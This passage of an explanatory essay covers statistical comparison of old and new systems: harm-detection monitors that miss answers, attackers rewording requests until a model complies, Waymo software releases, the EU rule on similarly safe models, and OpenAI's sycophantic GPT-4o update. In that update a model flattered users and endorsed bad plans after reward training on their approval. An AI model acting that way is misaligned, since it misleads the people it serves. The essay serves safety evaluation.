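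The missed answers are a bigger problem. If the program detects 90% of the old model's harmful answers but only 45% of the new one's, perhaps because the new model expresses the same information less directly, the rate of harmful answers could double without the program flagging any more of them. To find out how many the program misses, people have to read answers it did not flag. If they read 10,000 of these and find no harmful ones, the missed rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the 3/n rule, three times the rate the operator set out to measure. They would have to read 30,000 and find none to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000.

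Human review is therefore more efficient when it focuses on the unflagged answers most likely to be harmful, such as those scoring just below the program's threshold. If the operator chooses these answers at random with known probabilities, importance weighting can correct for the uneven selection. Chen and colleagues' filter also works with a poor machine score, because the cut-off comes from human ratings. However, the filter then discards more acceptable answers, so the model has to write more answers before one passes.

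### Users who search for failures

A rate measured on random requests describes users who are not trying to cause harm. Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request after each refusal. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts will succeed. Once one person has found a wording that works, others can copy it, so a request that was absent from the test may suddenly arrive thousands of times a day. No fixed limit on the density ratio covers such an increase. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers, and leave adaptive ones for later work.

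A better comparison for this threat gives skilled testers the same time and tools to attack each model, and measures how often they succeed or how many attempts they need. The operator should treat each tester, rather than each attempt, as one independent observation, because a tester who finds a trick will use it again. With 20 testers per model, the results could reveal a large difference but could not show that the models are within a narrow margin of each other.

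The testers also have to develop new attacks against the new model, because reusing old ones wouldn't show how it fares against people who have had time to study it. Attacks that once worked on the old model will tend to make the new one look safer, since they exploit the old model's weaknesses and miss those that only the new one has. If the old model's developers have since trained it to refuse those attacks, the comparison will favour the old model instead.

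## A new software release for a driving system

Fatal road crashes are even rarer than most of the harmful answers discussed so far. In *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below that of American drivers, which is 1.09 per 100 million miles. This follows from the 3/n rule. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

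Kalra and Paddock expected in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to prove their safety through test driving alone. The largest fleet now accumulates miles much faster. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 50.7 million in the last three months. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months.

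But driving software changes more often than that. Suppose a release stays in use for six weeks and covers 23 million miles without a death. The upper limit on its death rate is then about 13 per 100 million miles, 12 times the human rate. To claim a lower limit, the operator has to count miles that earlier releases drove.

### What Waymo's crash record combines

The table gives Waymo's crashes per million miles and the company's estimate for human drivers in the same places.

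| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles.

Waymo's crash record combines all versions of its software and hardware. Waymo explains that dividing the miles by version would reduce statistical power, and that studies of automatic braking also combine versions and even manufacturers. The record covers five metropolitan areas, with results for each area as well as for all five combined. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has too few miles. It decides whether each candidate release is safe enough in a separate review, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

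The combined record is good evidence that the service as a whole has fewer crashes than human drivers, but a bad release could easily go unnoticed in it. If the latest 23 million miles had twice the usual rate of injury crashes, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.73.

Subtracting the totals in the March 2026 edition of the record from those in the June edition gives about 27 injury crashes for the quarter, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 in the earlier miles. With 95% confidence, the quarter's rate was at most 0.73, so it had not doubled. This calculation assumes that Waymo did not revise its earlier counts, and the quarter may include several releases. The mix of cities also changed, with Los Angeles's share rising from 23% of the earlier miles to 30% of the new ones.

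Serious crashes are too rare for comparing a new release with the one it replaced. Waymo's figures imply only about three in the whole record. Showing that a new release has a lower rate than human drivers would take 14 million miles without a serious crash, which the fleet drives in less than four weeks. But ruling out a doubling of Waymo's own rate would take about 900 million miles, even if the old rate were known exactly.

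### All the earlier miles or none

An operator that counts every mile driven by earlier releases assumes that the new release has the same risk per mile and drives in the same conditions. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that RAND's calculation also assumes that the system and its use do not change.

An operator can disregard the old release's driving record, even if the developers changed only one line of code. The operator then doesn't have to make any claim about how similar the releases are, but each release starts with no record and may be replaced before it has driven far enough to show much about its safety.

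In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and a colleague (2020) offer a way to count part of the record. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor expresses beliefs as probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives. This normally requires a full probability distribution for the failure rates of both systems, which few assessors could justify. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the distribution that gives the worst result among those that fit them.

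### How much a belief in improvement is worth

Let $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be the unknown probabilities that each system fails on a random demand, such as an emergency in which it must shut down a reactor. The assessor states two beliefs:

$$P(p_{\text{old}}\le p_A)=1-\alpha,\qquad P(p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{old}})=c.$$

The old system's record supports the belief, with doubt $\alpha$, that its failure probability is at most $p_A$. A second belief, held with confidence $c$, is that the new system is no worse. If both beliefs are true, the new system's failure probability is also at most $p_A$. The probability that both are true is at least $w=c-\alpha$, because in the worst case the two beliefs are never false together.

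Littlewood and colleagues give an example with $p_A=0.001$, $\alpha=0.01$ and $c=0.9$, so $w$ is 0.89. In the worst case before any tests, the new system fails with probability 0.001 if both beliefs are true and every time if either is false. The expected failure probability is 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.111, over a hundred times the old system's limit.

Testing quickly reduces this figure, because a system that always fails cannot pass a single test. After $n$ demands without a failure, the worst case puts the remaining weight on a lower failure probability, $z$, and the expected failure probability is at most

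$$S=\frac{w\,p_A(1-p_A)^n+(1-w)\,z(1-z)^n}{w(1-p_A)^n+(1-w)(1-z)^n}.$$

The calculation chooses the $z$ that makes $S$ largest, which is high enough to be harmful but low enough to have plausibly survived the tests. After ten clean demands, $z$ is 0.096 and

$$S=\frac{0.00088+0.00385}{0.881+0.040}=0.0051.$$

After 1,000 clean demands, $S$ is 0.00104. Further testing cannot bring it below 0.001, because the assessor did not claim that the old system was better than $p_A$ or that the new one was better than the old. If $c$ is no larger than $\alpha$, $S$ stays at 1 whatever the test results.

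The same formula can apply to driving if each mile is a demand and each death is a failure. Suppose an old release has driven 275 million miles without a death, and an assessor is therefore 95% sure that its rate is at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table gives the worst-case expected deaths per 100 million miles for the new release.

| Miles by the new release, no deaths | 99% sure it is no worse | 90% sure | 50% sure |
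|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.4 | 7.2 | 34 |
| 23 million | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 275 million | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The old record helps a lot here. If the assessor is 90% confident in the new release, six weeks of driving bring the expected rate close to the old limit. But the expected rate is an average over the assessor's beliefs, whereas the 95% limit of 13 is calculated from the new miles alone. The worst case used to calculate the figure of 1.4 still includes a 6% chance that the release has five times the human death rate.

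The assessor also needs a reason for choosing $c$. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has quantified this belief. For bug fixes, they suggest 50% as a cautious value, since programmers improve software more often than they make it worse. Even with 90% confidence in each update, confidence in a series of updates falls quickly. If the 275 million miles came from a release five updates ago, the 10% doubts could add up to 50%. This is another form of the gradual decline described for medical software.

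Being certain that the new release is no worse than the old one does not justify reusing the old one's failure-rate distribution. In another of the paper's examples, which starts from a full distribution for the old system, the conservative estimate after 100,000 failure-free demands is about three times what reusing that distribution would give. The reused distribution gives some weight to very high failure rates, which failure-free tests quickly rule out. In the worst case, the new system instead has a moderate failure rate that the tests are less likely to expose.

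The formula also applies only to tests with no failures. It could be used for deaths as long as none have occurred, but not for injury crashes, which Waymo's fleet has every quarter.

### New roads, weather and vehicles

Driving in a new area adds another doubt. Littlewood and colleagues note that their mathematics also applies to an unchanged system moved to an environment believed to be no more demanding than the old one. Their example is a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket that engineers reused in Ariane 5, where this belief proved wrong.

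Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the new release is no worse and 90% sure that the new area is no more dangerous. With the 5% doubt about the old record, $w$ falls to 0.75. The new area also provides few miles at first. Waymo drove 3.2 million miles in Atlanta in the second quarter of 2026. If the system drove that many miles in a new area without a death, the worst-case expected rate would be 4.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about four times the human rate.

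Some hazards barely appear in the old record. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed a fault on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that the company recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove onto closed freeways. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that floodwater swept away an empty car that had driven onto a flooded road in San Antonio, which is not among the five areas in the record. Cars also drove onto a flooded street in Austin, which is in the record, so unfamiliar conditions can arise even in cities the record covers.

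Waymo says its record includes no appreciable snow. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it was preparing for driverless service in Denver, where snow is common, and had begun testing its software in a new model of car. Reweighting the old miles cannot show how a release drives in snow if none of those miles were snowy.

### Replaying recorded drives

Simulation lets developers test a new release before it reaches the road. When a test driver takes over, Waymo simulates what the car would have done without the intervention and looks for collisions and near misses. VentureBeat reports that engineers add these cases to a library for testing later software. Waymo concedes that these simulations cannot show exactly what would have happened, but considers them more realistic than invented scenes because everything up to the driver's intervention is real.

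As with agents, the recording becomes less reliable once the new release acts differently from the old one. Suppose the new release brakes earlier. If the recorded car behind continues at its original speed, the simulation shows a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided. Or suppose the old release hesitated at a junction, prompting another driver to go first. A new release that pulls out sooner might collide with that driver's recorded car. Developers can replace the recorded cars with simulated drivers who react, but these share the weakness of the simulated users in tests of agents.

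This uncertainty affects rear-end collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Their outcome depends heavily on how the following driver reacts.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The first result is weaker evidence about new faults, because a careful driver would not have started those conflicts but might start others.

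Replay is therefore more useful as evidence for the belief $c$ than as a substitute for miles. If a release handles thousands of recorded hazards at least as well as its predecessor, the assessor has a reason to raise $c$. A million simulated miles should not count as a million clean miles in the formula, because they contain only the hazards that the developers recorded or imagined.

### When a release fixes a known fault

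Developers can reasonably object to keeping a release on the road just to collect evidence, because its known faults would stay there too. After the flood in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, Waymo put an interim update on all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day to restrict driving in severe weather, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Waiting months for a statistically convincing comparison would have exposed more people to a hazard that the company already understood.

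But a fix may not work. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passes. Waymo said it had found a contributing software issue and believed updates would fix it. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the district counted at least five violations after the November 2025 update. Regulators later opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

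A fix can also add a new fault, although the school-bus case does not show that this one did. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a new part may meet its specification better than the old one and still make the whole system less reliable, if the specification is wrong. Suppose an update removes a fault that caused one injury crash per 10 million miles and adds one that causes one death per 100 million miles. At Waymo's recent mileage, the old fault would have caused about five crashes a quarter, so its removal would soon be noticeable. The new fault alone would cause about as many deaths per mile as human drivers do, but it would have a 60% chance of causing none in the first quarter.

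Running both releases at once on randomly chosen cars would keep changes in traffic and weather from skewing the comparison. Ruling out a doubling of injury crashes would take about 39 million miles with each release, by the earlier calculation for two small rates, or 20 weeks of the whole fleet's driving. Half of the cars would still have the known fault during that time.

Operators can reduce this conflict by avoiding the conditions that trigger the fault. Waymo stopped driving on freeways while it worked on the construction-zone problem, which protected people from the known fault and gave the company time to test the repair. This works only when the cars can avoid those conditions, and a taxi service cannot easily avoid every street where a school bus might stop.

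## A European rule for models similar to one already assessed

Developers of large language models also want to reuse evidence from one version for the next. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets a rule for this. Independent experts drafted the chapter to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. If a company finds that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one, the rule lightens some of its duties.

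The chapter applies only to the most advanced models and covers systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. Every company that signs must consider four of them: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; manipulation of whole populations or powerful decision-makers; and loss of human control over a model. The company makes a separate finding for each risk.

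Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), calls it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. The Act's legal duties for these companies took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The signatories meet regularly with the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the July 2026 meeting covered monitoring after release, but does not mention the rule on similar models.

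### The conditions

The company first needs a *safe reference model* for the risk in question. An earlier model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received a report on it.
2. The company has enough insight into its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the company's own models, and for any other model if the company has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights.
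3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model is similarly safe or safer if it meets three more:

1. After a search for risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. Its scores on relevant, state-of-the-art, light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
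3. The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The company must also allow for uncertainty, such as measurement error, with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

The company itself decides whether the new model qualifies. It has to justify its decision in its report to the AI Office, but the chapter does not require the Office to agree before the release. The table shows which duties become lighter if the model qualifies.

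| Duty | Usual rule | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Required unless the company can't find qualified ones | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required for that risk |
| New report every six months on the company's most capable models | Required, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
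| Public summary of the report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The company must still report to the AI Office, monitor the model in use and report serious incidents. The chapter does not expressly excuse it from running its own evaluations. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the evaluation organisation's template for a hypothetical developer, interprets the rule as allowing lighter evaluations.

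If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete everything it skipped for the new model. That is a long time for a model already in use, but the company must still restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary if it finds a risk unacceptable. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the case for its safety, it must complete a full assessment before releasing the change.

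### The rule as an equivalence claim

This is a statistical non-inferiority claim in which a higher score is worse. A model that scores higher on a test of bioweapons knowledge may be more dangerous, so the company has to rule out an increase in the score, not a decrease.

The company does not have to choose its latest or safest model as the reference, and it may use different references for different risks. A model released before July 2025 can be a reference even if it never had the full assessment. The chapter is unclear about whether a similar model can become the reference for the next one. Its provision on lost status implies that similar models have skipped parts of the full assessment, which would disqualify them as references. If so, losses can't build up through a chain of comparisons the way they can under some medical change plans.

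The measure is a set of benchmark scores, and the company decides which benchmarks are relevant. The population is less clear, because the chapter does not say how wide a range of requests a light-weight benchmark must cover. It does require evaluations to match the model's expected use and the skill of people who would misuse it, so a sample of average users is not enough.

It also sets no number for the "negligible margin of error". "Margin of error" usually means the uncertainty in an estimate, not the largest difference an equivalence test allows, and confusing the two would make weaker tests easier to pass. Suppose two models each answer about half of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly. If the analyst ignores the pairing, the 95% margin of error for the difference is 9.8 points, so a new model that scored 9 points higher would count as equal. With 2,000 questions, the margin of error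 would be 3.1 points, and the same model would not count as equal.

The word "negligible" and the demand for a safety margin both count against that interpretation. A better reading is that the company declares a margin in advance, say 2 points, and passes the model only if the upper confidence limit for its gain is below 2. With 200 questions and a disagreement rate of 10%, the new model would have to score at least 1.7 points lower than the reference to pass. With 2,000 questions, it could score up to 0.8 points higher and still pass.

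The comparison needs some allowance for chance. If a company tested an exact copy of the reference model with randomly sampled answers, the copy would score higher than the original about half the time on each benchmark. With four independent benchmarks, about 15 of every 16 attempts would produce a higher score on at least one.

### What the rule saves and what it can miss

Without such a rule, companies would have to repeat outside evaluations for many minor variants. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so five full rounds could take 100 business days. Qualified outside evaluators may also be hard to find, and testing barely changed variants would leave them less time for more capable models.

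The main objection is that light-weight benchmarks may not measure the behaviour that changed. A new model may be more likely than the old one to help with cyberattacks, even if it has no more knowledge of them. The third condition covers such differences, but only if the company knows about them or has other grounds for concern, and a company that never tests for a behaviour may have no reason to suspect it has changed. The finding also removes the requirement for outside evaluators, who might have looked for something the company had not considered. The rule is therefore easier to defend for a compressed copy of a model than for a version given new training that shapes its behaviour.

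METR's template avoids part of this problem by listing in advance the events that trigger a lighter evaluation, so nobody first has to judge whether a change is material. These events include every doubling of effective compute (a measure of how much training a model has had), every phase of post-training, and any new tools or wider access within the company. The template also requires a full assessment before release and after any material change, and deciding whether a change is material does depend on judgment. METR does not necessarily consider the template ideal, and the template repeats the phrase "negligible margin of error" without adding a number.

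The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* describes the model as performing "similarly" to Gemini 3.6 Flash on safety and tone. The newer model's text safety score, where lower is better, rose by 1.17 percentage points. It was also slightly worse on tone and unjustified refusals, slightly better on multilingual safety, and unchanged on images. The table gives no standard errors or margins for these differences. A rise of 1.17 points may be tolerable if the old model broke the safety policies on 20% of the test prompts, but if it did so on 1%, the rate has more than doubled.

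### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update shows that a new version can do well on the measures in use but fail on one that nobody tracked. It was released more than two months before the code of practice, so the European rule did not apply to it.

OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT users on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users even when that made its advice worse. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

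Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of tasks, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no evaluation for it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and released the update because users had responded well.

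A larger A/B test would probably not have changed the decision, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and it also looked at such ratings in its A/B tests. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, training on the ratings can make a model more sycophantic and improve its test results at the same time.

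OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have ruled out this interaction.

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is indirect or qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers test some versions early, give more weight to expert testers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

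OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so this case can't show that every such doubt should stop a release. A developer can instead measure what worried the testers. For sycophancy, it could write prompts in which users propose bad plans and count how often each version endorses them. With a 10% disagreement rate and a 2-point margin, the sample-size formula used earlier gives about 1,550 prompts, far fewer than the number of people who received the update.

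### A margin for every measure

The developer could have known that sycophancy mattered before any tester complained. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's model specification had a whole section against it. A specification like this is a good starting point for choosing what to measure, because each behaviour it rules out needs a test. Developers should also ask what a new reward might encourage besides the behaviour they want. A broad score for general quality is not enough. Anthropic found this when an instruction to shorten answers harmed coding but passed evaluations that were too narrow to reveal the harm.

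Each measure then needs its own margin, because an average across measures can hide a serious loss on one of them. Suppose a developer compares two versions on three measures, with a margin of 2 points for each, and has enough data to make chance errors negligible.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Change | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that users approve of | 70% | 76% | 6 points better | yes |
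| Mathematics problems solved | 80% | 81% | 1 point better | yes |
| Bad plans endorsed | 10% | 15% | 5 points worse | no |

On average, the new version is (6 + 1 − 5)/3 = 0.67 points better, but it endorses half as many bad plans again. Let $\Delta_j$ be the true loss on measure $j$ and $\delta_j$ its margin. The developer should require

$$\Delta_j<\delta_j\quad\text{for every }j,$$

and should approve the new version only if every measure passes its own non-inferiority test. As with tests across groups, this needs more data but no correction for the number of tests.

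The European rule partly follows this logic. The scores must all be lower or equal, apart from the small allowances, so a company can't offset a clearly higher score on biology with a lower one on cyberattacks. But this protects only against higher scores on the benchmarks the company chose.

A developer may have good reason to accept a loss on one measure for a gain on another. For example, it might accept up to 3 points more unjustified refusals if harmful answers fell by at least 1 point. The increase in refusals needs a limit because a model that refused every request would never give a harmful answer but would be useless. If the developer declares this trade before the test, it can test both conditions and approve the new version only if both are met. Looking for a trade after seeing the results will nearly always turn up a gain to set against the loss. With five independent measures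 and no true change in any, at least one will appear to improve about 97% of the time.
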